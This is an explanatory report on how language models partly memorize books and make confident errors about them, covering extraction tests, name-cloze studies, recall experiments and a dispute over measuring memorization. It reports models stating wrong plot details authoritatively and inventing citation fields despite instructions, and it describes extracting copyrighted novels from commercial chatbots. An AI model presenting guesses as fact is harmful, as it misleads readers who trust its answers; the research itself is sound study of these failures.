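# Partial memorization and confident errors about well-known texts

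## What does it mean to half-remember a text?

Large language models produce text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word, an ability they learn from huge collections of writing that include novels, poems, plays and scriptures. A model can recite a handful of these works almost word for word. It retains only parts of many others, such as the title, the main characters, a few famous lines and the outline of the plot. Partial memorization means that a model can reproduce or use some of a text's wording or content but not the rest. This matters because a model often answers questions about the missing parts too, and a wrong answer can read as smoothly as a right one.

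Beasley-Murray, who teaches a university course on long books, encountered this with Roberto Bolaño's novel *The Savage Detectives*, in which two poets, Ulises Lima and Arturo Belano, search for a vanished writer. In an undated blog post, *The Savage Detectives VI*, he describes asking the free version of ChatGPT ten questions about the book. Its plot summary was good, and some of its remarks on the novel's themes were good enough that he wished he had made them in class.

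ChatGPT's mistakes began with Amadeo Salvatierra, a minor character whose account of one visit runs through the long middle part of the book. Its summary had left him out. When asked about him directly, it said that Belano, Lima and a third poet, García Madero, visit him early in the novel. García Madero is not there, and the account of the visit does not finish until page 588. ChatGPT made more mistakes when questioned further, such as placing Lima's last appearance in Europe instead of Mexico City. It sounded authoritative throughout, and Beasley-Murray admits that he might have gone along with it if he had not finished the novel that same week.

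This is only one conversation, and it doesn't show how much of the novel the model had stored. The model's answers may draw more on critics and reviewers than on Bolaño, which is an ordinary way to half-remember a book. Dutta, Datta and colleagues (2025), who test models on films and novels in *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?*, also allow that a model may have been trained only on reviews or a Wikipedia plot summary of a work.

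### Why training stores texts unevenly

*Language Models* (Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith, 2023), an introduction for non-specialists, describes language modeling as automated next-word prediction. In training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token a little more probable. The procedure doesn't store a book as a unit. The model memorizes a passage when enough of these small adjustments push in the same direction, most obviously because the passage is repeated in the training text.

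In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) tested how repetition affects memorization. They inserted book passages and other texts into training data, each a random number of times from 0 to 256, and trained models on the result. How well a model memorized a text depended on how often it appeared relative to the size of the whole corpus, so a text that appeared once in a small corpus was memorized better than the same text in a large one. Models could also forget inserted text that did not appear again later in training. The models were small compared with commercial ones, but because the number of copies was assigned at random, the experiment provides stronger causal evidence than observing finished products usually does.

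A book's best-known lines are repeated in reviews, essays, quotation sites and other books, while its full text seldom is. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of 200 books 14 models had memorized. The seven largest models, built by several different companies, had all memorized the same two regions of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, both of which contain famous quotations with many copies online. Phi 4 is an even clearer case because its developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books. It could still complete four short stretches of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, including a passage from the King James Bible and a line from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama, both of which Coates quotes. The effect of repetition is strongest for older classics. *Apertus* (2025), the report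 on an open model of that name, describes a test on 10,672 passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of public-domain books. The 22 passages that the model reproduced most closely all came from canonical works such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems and the Bible.

The differences between books are just as large. With the model Llama 3.1 70B, Cooper and colleagues could extract about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* in short pieces, about 12.5% of *Beloved*, and almost none of the play *M. Butterfly*. Results for most of the 200 books were similar to those for *M. Butterfly*. These percentages depend on the test. With longer opening passages as prompts, the figure for *Beloved* rose to nearly 80%, so a model can memorize a passage and still fail to reproduce it from a short prompt.

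A model can also retain more than a text's wording. *FictionalQA* (2025) distinguishes verbatim memorization, where the model reproduces training text exactly, from factual memorization, where it reproduces the content in different words, and stylistic memorization, where the output has the surface features of the original but a different meaning. A fluent mistake about a novel may well resemble stylistic memorization, with the right names and style but the wrong event.

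A model can also half-remember a text as short as a single reference. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked GPT-4.1 for 100 references to computer-science papers and checked each by hand. Fifteen were fully correct, 17 matched no known paper, and 68 matched a real paper but got some of the particulars wrong. The model got titles and first authors right most readily, but needed far more exposure to get journals, volumes and page numbers right. One reference gave the correct title of a real paper with invented co-authors, volume and page numbers, although Niimi had told the model to leave blank any field it was unsure of. The study used citation counts as a rough proxy for how often a paper appears in training data, but the pattern is strong. Above roughly 1,200 citations, GPT-4.1 reproduced records nearly verbatim.

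### The claim, and what it compares

A model's parametric memory is what its weights store from training, as opposed to text that a user supplies in the prompt. Closed-book answering relies on parametric memory alone, without the text or a search tool. Abstention means declining to answer, such as by saying "I don't know". A confident error is a wrong answer that the model gives without hedging, or to which it assigns high probability.

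That last definition excludes hedged answers. When ChatGPT wrote that Belano was "possibly present during a conflict" in Africa, the answer was weak, since Bolaño puts him in the middle of the Liberian civil war, but it was not a confident error. The claim that García Madero went along on the visit was a confident error. In a starker example, from *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

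A model may have stored a text thoroughly, stored it partly, or never seen it. The central claim is that partly stored texts produce the most confident errors on comparable closed-book questions when the model is allowed to abstain. The reasoning is that a model that has stored the full text can answer correctly, while one that has never seen it may abstain. A model that has stored only part of the text recognizes enough to attempt an answer but lacks what it needs to get the answer right.

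The phrase "the most" makes the claim ambiguous. In an invented example, a model answers 100 questions on each of three books and never hedges when it is wrong.

| Book (invented figures) | Answered | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Errors per question | Errors per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thoroughly stored | 95 | 90 | 5 | 5 | 5% | about 5% |
| Partly stored | 90 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 40% | about 44% |
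| Never seen | 10 | 2 | 8 | 90 | 8% | 80% |

Errors per question is the number of wrong answers divided by all questions asked, including abstentions. The partly stored book is by far the worst on this measure, at 40% compared with 8% for the unseen book. Errors per answer divides the wrong answers by only the questions the model chose to answer, and on this measure the unseen book is worst, at 80% compared with 44% for the partly stored one. Both calculations are correct, so the claim that half-remembered books are the most dangerous is ambiguous without a stated measure.

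A third quantity links the two. The attempt rate is the share of questions a model answers, and

errors per question = attempt rate × errors per answer.

The attempt rate rises ninefold, from 10% for the unseen book to 90% for the partly stored one. Errors per answer fall by a factor of only 1.8, so errors per question rise fivefold. In general, partial storage increases errors per question only when it raises the attempt rate by a larger factor than it lowers errors per answer.

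The claim therefore depends heavily on how a model behaves with books it has never seen. Suppose the model in the example had attempted 60 questions on the unseen book instead of 10, with the same 80% failure rate. It would have made 48 errors, and the unseen book would be worst by both measures, even though the model's memory of the books had not changed. At 50 attempts, the unseen book would tie for the most errors. Anyone who wants to test the claim has to report abstentions for this reason.

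The better measure depends on how the answers will be used. If someone sends a model a fixed list of questions and uses whatever answers come back, errors per question is more useful because it determines how many false statements end up in their work. Errors per answer is more useful to someone deciding whether to believe an answer they already have.

It is not always obvious which measure a published score uses. Dutta and colleagues had five models judge statements about 1,000 novels as true, false or "I don't know", and left the "I don't know" responses out of the headline score. The models were right on 89% to 93% of the statements they judged, so they made errors in 7% to 11% of their answers. (Models also wrote and labeled the statements, so some of the labels are probably wrong.) Plain accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, gives neither measure because it treats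 an abstention like a false answer. It would rank the unseen book in the example last, with 2%, even though the model produced five times as many falsehoods about the partly stored one. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

The three states are also less distinct than the table implies. Phi 4 had fragments of a book that its developers never gave it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) also stress in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* that failure to extract a passage is no evidence that it was absent from training, since models do not memorize everything they see and cannot always reproduce what they do memorize. A safer example of an unseen text is a book that came out after the model's training ended. In the 2025 study of 200 books, Cooper and colleagues tested one such novel, *Great Big Beautiful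 Life*, and could extract only the copyright notice and some popular quotations.

### Three errors that look alike

A wrong statement about a book can arise in at least three ways, and a reader who sees only the statement usually cannot tell which one occurred.

Misreading is the easiest to set aside. If a user pastes a chapter into the prompt and the model still gets a detail wrong, the error does not come from parametric memory, so it does not count for or against a claim about closed-book answering. Kalai and colleagues call errors that contradict the prompt intrinsic, and errors that contradict the training data or the outside world extrinsic. In their example of an intrinsic error, DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK" and answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials.

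Faithful repetition happens when a model reproduces a mistake in its training data. Suppose a popular study guide gives a character the wrong profession and a hundred websites copy the error. A model that names the wrong profession has reproduced its sources accurately, and memorizing them better would only entrench the error. Kalai and colleagues describe this as "garbage in, garbage out".

The central claim is about faulty reconstruction, in which the model has some of the pieces, lacks the one that the question asks for, and generates something that fits. In an example from Niimi, GPT-4.1 cited a marketing paper that does not exist, but some of the author names, the opening of the title and the journal all came from real publications. A leading question can trigger the same process. Dutta and colleagues asked models about "the scene with the Hitler reference" in 1,000 well-known films.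 GPT-5 said that 46% of the films had one, while the researchers put the true share at about 12%.

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses the clinical term confabulation for errors that persist no matter what one changes when asking the question, and attributes them to missing or inaccessible memory. The information may never have been in the training data, or it may have been there but the model learned it too weakly. This report needs to separate these two causes, though grouping them is sensible for most purposes, because it compares books the model never saw with books it half-remembers.

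Three checks can help identify the cause of an error. If the error disappears when the model is given the text, the cause was probably faulty memory. If the same mistake is widespread on the web, the model more likely learned it through repetition. If the answer changes with every attempt, as with the three birthdays, the model is probably guessing, because a firmly stored mistake should tend to recur.

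Even so, a faulty reconstruction can become a stored mistake. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) reports that models can memorize details they made up during post-training, the later stage of training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. On 39 questions whose options included both the true detail and the model's own invention, the number of correct choices fell from 27 to 15 after one pass through the training material, and choices of the invention rose from 8 to 14. Someone searching the original books and websites would not find the source of these mistakes.

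## How is memorization of a book measured?

To classify a book as thoroughly stored, partly stored or unseen, researchers prompt the model and compare its output with the book, because nobody can read a novel directly out of the weights. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) describes memorization as a property of the trained model, and extraction, the reproduction of stored text in the model's output, as its observable consequence. A test based on prompting can count a good guess as memorized text, or miss text that the model holds but did not produce when prompted.

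### Guessing a missing name

An early test for books was the name cloze, a fill-in-the-blank exercise in which the blank is a character's name. In *Speak, Memory* (2023), Chang, Soni and colleagues applied it to 571 works of fiction published between 1749 and 2020. They took 100 passages of 40 to 60 tokens from each book, each with a single name, which they hid. One passage, from Chinua Achebe's *Things Fall Apart*, describes a man and his family going to the farm with seed-yams after heavy rain. GPT-4 correctly answered "Okonkwo". One of the researchers tried the task using only the passages and scored 0%. Always answering "Mary", the most common name in the set, would have scored 0.6%.

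GPT-4 filled in 98% of the names in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, 76% in the first *Harry Potter* novel and 57% in *1984*. It scored much lower on most books. Its average was about 24% for novels published before 1923, nearly as high for science fiction and fantasy, and 2% for English-language fiction from outside the United States and Britain. Scores tended to be higher for books quoted on more web pages. The correlation between GPT-4's score and the number of Google results was 0.74 for works published before 1928 and 0.37 for later works.

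However, a model can supply the right name without remembering the passage. Zhang, Seminck and Amsili (2024), in *Remember to Forget*, repeated the test with openly available models and examined the passages. The software that screened out second names had left in words such as "Muggles" and "Quidditch", which identify *Harry Potter*, and had sometimes missed names such as "Hogwarts". The dialect of the gamekeeper Hagrid also identifies the series. A model that recognizes a book can guess its main character, who was the correct answer for 29.48% of all the passages. GPT-4 averaged only 6.81% across all the books. *Alice* looks especially vulnerable to this shortcut, because a model that recognizes Wonderland can answer "Alice" every time and will probably often be right.

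In its answers on J.R.R. Tolkien's *The Silmarillion*, ChatGPT never gave the name Melkor, which was correct for eight passages. It answered Aragorn, a hero of *The Lord of the Rings*, four times and was wrong each time. It had apparently recognized Tolkien's world and supplied a more famous name from it. Chang and colleagues likewise found that wrong answers leaned toward names from memorized books. These mistakes do not show whether the model would have abstained if allowed to, because the prompt told it to guess even when uncertain.

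A good score also doesn't prove that the model trained on the whole book. Zhang and colleagues tested the open model OLMo 7B at 14 points during its training. Its scores on *Pride and Prejudice* and another public-domain novel jumped near the end, when the full texts had probably just entered the training data. On *The Silmarillion*, which is still in copyright, the model got a name right early on and its score then changed little. This suggests that scattered excerpts and quotations were enough to produce that score.

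### Continuing a passage word for word

Extraction tests require the model to produce more than a name. In the standard version, a researcher takes 100 consecutive tokens from a book, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it produces the other 50 (about 37 words). In greedy extraction, the model outputs its single most probable token at each step, so a given opening always produces the same continuation. The passage counts as extracted only if all 50 tokens match.

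Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization*, used a looser variant in which they prompted the model with 500 tokens and scored how much its next 30 overlapped with the original. They generated a close copy of all of *Alice* from its first 500 tokens by feeding the output of Llama 3 70B back in as the next prompt. Other books were much harder to recover. In a test of 32 books with the related Llama 3.1, books with more ratings on the review site Goodreads tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.5). Books added to Project Gutenberg after the training cutoff scored low, as did two obscure books added earlier. Ma and colleagues could not tell whether those two were missing from the training data or appeared in it too rarely.

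Measured memorization also depends on the version of the model. The base version of Llama 3.1, which continues whatever text it receives, reproduced the typical passage of *Alice* perfectly. The chat version scored low on all nine books in the same comparison. Ma and colleagues attribute this mainly to a change in how the model interacts with users rather than a loss of stored text. A chatbot that fails to recite a book may therefore still have memorized it.

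Greedy extraction also has an all-or-nothing result. If the true token comes a close second at a single step, the whole passage fails, and it gets the same score as a passage of which the model knows nothing. Probabilistic extraction avoids this by calculating the extraction probability, which is the chance that the model, given the opening, generates the true continuation. For a passage *z* made up of tokens z₁ to z₁₀₀, this is

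p_z = Pr(z₅₁ | z₁…z₅₀) × Pr(z₅₂ | z₁…z₅₁) × … × Pr(z₁₀₀ | z₁…z₉₉).

Each factor is the probability that the model assigns to the true next token, given all the true text before it. A researcher can compute p_z by running the passage through the model once and multiplying the 50 probabilities, without generating thousands of samples. The studies below use a common setting in which the model samples only from its 40 most probable tokens at each step, so p_z is exactly zero if any true token falls outside the top 40.

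A p_z of 0.5 means that the model produces the exact continuation in about half of its attempts. In the study of 200 books, Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if p_z was at least 0.001, or one attempt in a thousand. This threshold is demanding because a product of 50 probabilities shrinks quickly. To reach it, the model has to give the true tokens a geometric mean probability of about 87%, since 0.87⁵⁰ ≈ 0.001, and normal prose offers a writer far more choice than such a high figure implies. Even if the model gives 47 tokens a probability of 100%, the other three must average at least 10%, because 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

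Apart from a few widely copied lines, the most probable of roughly 62,000 passages in the unseen novel *Great Big Beautiful Life* was 13 orders of magnitude below this threshold. The threshold is therefore cautious and probably misses much memorized text. It also depends on the length of the continuation. If each token has a probability of 90%, a 50-token continuation has a probability of about 0.5% and a 100-token one 0.0027%, so results from tests of different lengths are not directly comparable.

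### Counting near misses

Exact matching can fail because of a comma. Near-verbatim extraction allows a limited number of differences, usually counted by edit distance: the smallest number of single-token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, allow up to five edits in a continuation of 50 tokens. They then add up the probabilities of all the continuations that qualify:

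near-verbatim p_z = the sum of Pr(v | z₁…z₅₀) over every continuation *v* within five edits of the true one.

They illustrate this with a passage from *The Great Gatsby* and Llama 1 13B, a Meta model from 2023. The greedy continuation has a probability of 0.1477 and is slightly wrong. The exact continuation has a probability of 0.1431. A third version, also slightly wrong, has 0.0671. Greedy extraction with exact matching records a failure here, although the model would produce Fitzgerald's exact words about one time in seven. Adding the three versions gives

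0.1477 + 0.1431 + 0.0671 = 0.3579,

which is more than one time in three. Including the other close variants that the researchers found raises the total to at least 0.716, five times the figure for the exact text. By one measure the model has not memorized this passage, and by another it reproduces the passage nearly word for word on about seven attempts in ten. Its preferred version is a slight misquotation.

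The total is a minimum because nobody can check every variant. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, allowing two substitutions in 50 tokens gives more than a trillion variants. Cooper and colleagues use a search that keeps the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step, then add up the close matches among the results. Repeated sampling would also work, but a reliable estimate for a passage near the 0.001 threshold would take about 100,000 samples.

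The choice of measure changes the results considerably. With OLMo 2 32B and passages from Wikipedia articles in its training data, greedy extraction with exact matching succeeded on 0.61% of passages. Calculating probabilities instead raised this to 1.42%, and also allowing five edits raised it to 2.57%. With Llama 2 70B and *The Great Gatsby*, 1,606 passages passed the threshold only when near matches counted, and for 1,289 of those, the exact continuation had a probability of zero.

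Many of the differences are trivial. In one passage, the model's version differed only by a space after a dash. Other differences were in spelling, punctuation or small details of syntax, and Cooper and colleagues suggest that the training data may have included several editions. However, edit distance does not measure changes in meaning. A wrong name or a missing "not" can add as little to the distance as a misplaced space, and either can fall within an allowance of five tokens. A near-verbatim match is strong evidence that the model has stored the wording of a passage, but much weaker evidence that every detail in its output is correct.

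### Mapping a whole book

Cooper and colleagues moved a 100-token window through each of their 200 books, ten characters at a time, to find out which parts a model had memorized. *The Great Gatsby* yielded about 27,000 overlapping passages. They then calculated each book's coverage, the share of its characters that lie within at least one extractable continuation, and drew maps showing the highest extraction probability at each point in the text.

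These maps show differences that averages hide. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 0.6% of passages sampled at random from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that was part of its training data, but it had memorized essentially all of *1984*. The next table compares the first *Harry Potter* novel with Richard Kadrey's fantasy novel *Sandman Slim*. Both are in Books3, which all three models were trained on.

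| Model | Book | Coverage at p_z ≥ 1% | Coverage at p_z ≥ 10% | Coverage at p_z ≥ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
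| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

The percentage of a book that a model has memorized means little without the threshold. The figure of about 96% for *Harry Potter* uses the lowest threshold, which counts passages that the model reproduces word for word in at least 0.1% of attempts. At a threshold of 50%, the figure is less than half of the novel.

Models of similar size also memorize very different amounts of the same book. Llama 3.1 70B covered about 49% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, compared with about 6% for Qwen 2.5 72B and 4% for DeepSeek V1 67B. Within the Llama family, later models generally memorized more of a given book than earlier models in the same size class. A result for one model therefore does not carry over to another, or even to its successor.

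Memorization can be just as uneven within a single book. Given long enough openings, Llama 3.1 70B could continue most of *We Were Eight Years in Power*. But some sections, including parts of the stretch between about 75,000 and 120,000 characters into the book, it could not continue even when given the preceding 800 tokens. The model had memorized the text of *1984* but not the editor's foreword in the same file. A book's overall percentage is a poor guide for someone asking about a particular scene, because the model may not have memorized that scene.

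A model with high coverage of a book may still be unable to recite it from start to finish, because the test supplies a new piece of the true text before every continuation. A user would need at least half the book to recover the other half this way. *Harry Potter* is an exception. Cooper and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B generate the entire novel from only the first few words of its opening chapter, with a similarity to the original of 0.992 out of 1. The differences were mostly in formatting and spelling.

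These tests use models whose weights anyone can download. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper et al., 2026) tested commercial products in August and September 2025. Two of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3, continued the opening of the first *Harry Potter* novel when simply asked to. Gemini's output contained 76.8% of the book and Grok's 70.3%, counting only near-verbatim blocks of at least 100 words in the right order. Gemini's longest block was 9,070 words. Most of the study's experiments recovered 10% of a book or less, but even a small percentage can be a lot of text. Grok 3 reproduced 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, or about 3,700 words.

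Ahmed and colleagues briefly inspected the output that did not match the book and noticed that it often kept the book's characters, themes and plot elements. They did not measure how often, and some of the unmatched output was the book's actual text, repeated or in the wrong order. Still, their observation is what one would expect from faulty reconstruction. The extraction score counts all of this output as a failure to match and does not measure how convincing it would be to a reader.

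### When a match is not a memory

A match between a model's output and a book is evidence of memorization only if the model was unlikely to produce the same text otherwise. A dispute over this began in 2026. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues fine-tuned three commercial models to expand plot summaries into prose, and reported that the models then reproduced up to 85–90% of copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data. The paper counts a word in a book as reproduced if it falls within a run of at least five words that also appears in any of the 100 outputs generated for each excerpt.

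Cooper (2026) calls this measurement invalid in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*. Cooper is the first author of the 200-book and near-verbatim studies, and so has a competing method to defend. One objection is that five words are far too few to show memorization. Any competent writer might produce "two cups on the table", and the usual minimum in the field is 50 tokens. For 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the reported coverage was between 20% and 51%, even though no output shared more than 20 consecutive words with the excerpt it was based on.

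Cooper also objects that the prompts could leak the text. Each prompt contained a summary about half as long as the excerpt, with the events in their original order and sometimes the book's own phrases. Liu and colleagues removed any five-word overlaps with the prompt from their matches, but some leaks can remain. In Cooper's invented example, a summary says that a hobbit named Frodo and his companion Sam decided one night to go down to the marsh. A model could turn that into "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" without ever having seen the book, and this would count as eight memorized words.

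Cooper points out that the study did not run the same procedure on books published after the models were trained, which would have shown how many matches arise in these ways. Liu and colleagues did repeat the experiment with further training on synthetic stories instead of real books. They described the result as near-zero extraction, although GPT-4o's coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* was still 19.4%. Cooper replies that the same figure cannot count as almost nothing in a control and as a fifth of a book in the main results.

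Cooper accepts that the longest matches, of up to about 460 words, are real extraction, because no summary could explain them. It is unknown how much of the 85–90% consists of such text, so the critique does not show that the models had memorized little. The proportion matters in copyright cases, and Cooper decided to publish the critique after actual and prospective plaintiffs asked about the paper. On the other side, Lemley, who has co-written several studies with Cooper, has represented AI companies in copyright suits, as both disclose.

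To test how much apparent memorization could be guessing, Cooper and colleagues, in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B with 5,000 passages from entries dated after its training. When the test required only ten tokens, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the later ones, so guessing could account for about a quarter of the apparent memorization. A 50-token test identified far fewer passages, but almost all of them were memorized. The rates were 0.74% for the training passages and 0.04% for the later ones, and the 0.04% came from a single passage that turned out to have been in the training data after all.

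The same study lists *Speak, Memory* among the works that relied on short matches without a comparison of this kind. The human score of 0% is only a partial substitute. It shows that people could not infer the names from the passages, but people have far fewer character names to guess from than GPT-4 does. The near-zero scores on most of the 571 books are more reassuring, since a model that could work out names from context alone should have done so for obscure novels too.

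For individual books, Cooper and colleagues paired a title in Llama's training data with a newer one by the same author, such as *The Hunger Games* with *Sunrise on the Reaping*. They removed older material from the newer book, including its quotations from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", and used the highest extraction probability among the remaining passages as the threshold. For Llama 3.1 70B, these thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹, far below 0.001. Each threshold is based on only one newer book and depends on how well the two books match.

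By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. But it would reproduce only 12.3% of the book word for word within 100,000 attempts, or 18.7% allowing for small differences. Extracting a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second. For much of the novel, training made the true wording far more probable than the wording of an unseen book would be, but the model will almost always write something else. An extraction test with a practical limit on attempts cannot distinguish this sentence-level partial memorization from no memorization.

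### What extraction scores leave out

All of these measures concern wording, so none of them shows whether a model can answer questions about a book. In *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, Sag makes a related objection to *Cloze Encounters*, which used name-cloze scores to argue that access to pirated books improves a model's performance. He questions whether a test designed to reveal memorization can simply be used as a test of general ability. Chang and colleagues did find some connection between memorization and ability: GPT models were better at estimating the publication year of memorized books, and how much time passes within a scene. But Zhang and colleagues consider the evidence for such effects equivocal, and neither task tests whether a model knows what happens in the story.

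An extraction test also gives the model more help than a reader's question does, because it supplies the author's exact words up to the point where the model has to continue. Someone who asks which characters visited Amadeo Salvatierra supplies a name and a paraphrase, and the answer may depend on passages hundreds of pages apart. A model could recite both passages when given their openings and still fail to connect them. Conversely, a model that can recite almost none of *M. Butterfly* may well have learned from reviews how the play ends.

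## What can a model do with a text it has only partly stored?

A model may have stored a detail from a book and still fail to produce it when asked. Encoding means having a fact stored, recall means producing it unaided, and recognition means picking it out from alternatives. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured all three in 13 models. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, from Google Research, contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia articles, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

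### Stored facts that a model cannot recall

To test encoding, Calderon and colleagues gave a model the article's own text, typically about 100 words, up to the point just before the answer, and had it finish the statement. Chat models sometimes continue a text without stating the fact, so another version replaced the last sentence with a question. Both versions supply the original wording, as an extraction test does, but they accept a correct answer in any words.

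To test recall, the researchers removed the article text and asked four questions. Two were direct, which means that they followed the order of the article, from the band to the club. The other two were reversed and asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. Each model answered every question eight times, and another model graded the answers. The grade for a question is

grade = correct answers ÷ (correct answers + incorrect answers).

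This leaves out responses that were only partly right, impossible to check, or not an attempt at an answer, which made up less than 5% of the total. A fact counts as encoded if the grade is above 0.5 on at least one of the two encoding tests. It counts as known only if the grade is above 0.5 on all four recall questions.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but they could not recall 26–34% of them without thinking, the intermediate text that many models generate before their final answer. Even with thinking, they failed on 11–12%. These failures were wrong answers, not abstentions, because the grading ignores responses that don't attempt an answer. However, the instructions asked for only a short answer, which does not encourage a model to write "I don't know".

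The scoring also makes the gap look wider than it is, because a model has to pass only one of two tests for encoding but all four for recall. A model with a 90% chance of passing each test, independently of the rest, would pass at least one of two 99% of the time (1 − 0.1²) but all four only 66% of the time (0.9⁴), even though it was equally good at both tasks. Tests of the same fact are not independent, so the real effect must be smaller. The gap also remains in a fairer comparison that uses only direct questions, where GPT-5 failed on about 17% of the facts it had encoded.

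Gemini 3 Pro stored rare facts almost as often as popular ones but recalled them much less often. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most visited fifth. The model had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Among the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones.

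Reversed questions were also harder. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts on direct questions and 74% on reversed ones. But when the researchers offered four possible answers, nine of the 13 models did better on reversed questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. The models evidently had some stored connection from the club to the band, although they often could not use it to produce the band's name. Readers often ask reversed questions about books, for example when they describe a scene and want to know which novel it comes from.

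Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. With Gemini 3 Pro, it added 20.1 points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones, and with GPT-5, it added 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones. Across the models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts a model had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with only 5–20% of the facts it had not encoded.

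It is not obvious why thinking helps, since saying where a band first played requires no reasoning. The models' answers became more consistent with thinking, which counts against the explanation that it produces more varied answers, one of which happens to be right. Thinking might also let a model infer the fact from other things it has stored. Calderon and colleagues think it more likely that thinking helps a model find the stored fact itself, and they compare this to a person who has a name on the tip of their tongue. The low recovery rate for facts that were not encoded fits their explanation. It is weaker evidence against inference, because a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it.

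These results come from an encyclopedia that developers are likely to favor when choosing training data, so they don't imply that the same models have stored 95% of a typical novel. The smaller models in the study are a better guide to what happens when storage is incomplete. Gemma 3 1B had not encoded 85% of the facts and couldn't answer them some other way, while for the 27-billion-parameter version the figure was 23%. The larger version stored far more, but a larger share of its remaining errors came from failed recall. When a model gets a minor scene in a little-discussed book wrong, it may not have stored the scene, or it may have failed to recall it. Thinking can be expected to help much only if the scene is in the weights.

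### Learning the words and learning the facts

A model can also learn the wording of a document without becoming much better at answering questions about it. *FictionalQA* provides the clearest evidence because its documents describe invented events, which no model could have seen before. GPT-4o invented the events and wrote a fact sheet about each one, a structured list of people, places and other details. From each sheet, it wrote documents in five styles: news articles, blog posts, encyclopedia entries, social media feeds and corporate documents. It also wrote questions, and the researchers kept only those that GPT-4o could not answer without seeing the documents.

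They then trained Llama and Gemma models on text that was 5% fiction and 95% ordinary web pages. The models memorized the fact sheets almost immediately, but training on the sheets improved multiple-choice scores the least, while training on the varied documents improved them the most. The scores rose within the first few passes through the documents, well before the strongest models could recite all of the endings. There were far fewer fact sheets than documents, so each sheet appeared more often in training, and the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of variety from the effect of repetition.

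If this carries over to real books, a model may learn more about a plot from a hundred differently worded accounts of it than from a hundred copies of the same page. That would explain how a model can discuss a novel competently but not recite any of it. It would also mean a model could store a famous speech perfectly, because the speech is copied everywhere in identical form, yet learn little about who is listening to it.

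*FictionalQA* kept a third of its invented events out of the training data entirely, yet the models' scores rose almost as much on questions about those events as on questions about the events in the training data. The invented events may overlap more than intended, or the models may have learned what sort of answer such documents tend to contain. *FictionalQA* cannot determine how much of the improvement came from learning particular facts. A model that has learned the general character of a set of texts can evidently choose better answers about a text it has never read, and the same ability could make its wrong answers more plausible.

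Models can also use some of their knowledge of a book when its text is translated, although memorized wording is then of little direct use. In *OWL*, Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues (2025) matched passages from 20 English novels with the published Spanish, Turkish and Vietnamese translations. They also machine-translated the passages into six languages, including Yoruba and Tahitian, in which they found no published version of any of the books. Models had to identify a passage's book and author, or fill in a missing character name as in the name cloze.

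| Passages given to GPT-4o | Title and author correct | Missing name correct |
|---|---|---|
| English original | 92.3% | 38.6% |
| Published translations | 83.4% | 19.7% |
| New machine translations | 69.4% | 6.3% |

GPT-4o still identified more than two-thirds of the passages when they were in languages in which it had almost certainly never seen them. Its ability to supply a missing name, which depends more on the particular passage, nearly disappeared. Accuracy was close to zero on novels published in 2024, which were probably too recent to be in the training data.

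Much of this identification depended on names, which translation usually leaves recognizable. When the researchers masked the character's name, average accuracy across all the models in the study fell from 36.5% to 6.7% on the new translations and from 63.8% to 33.6% on the English originals. Shuffling the words of a passage lowered accuracy much less, by 3–8 points on the new translations. A model can therefore identify a novel from a name and a handful of words even if it has stored little about the scene in the passage.

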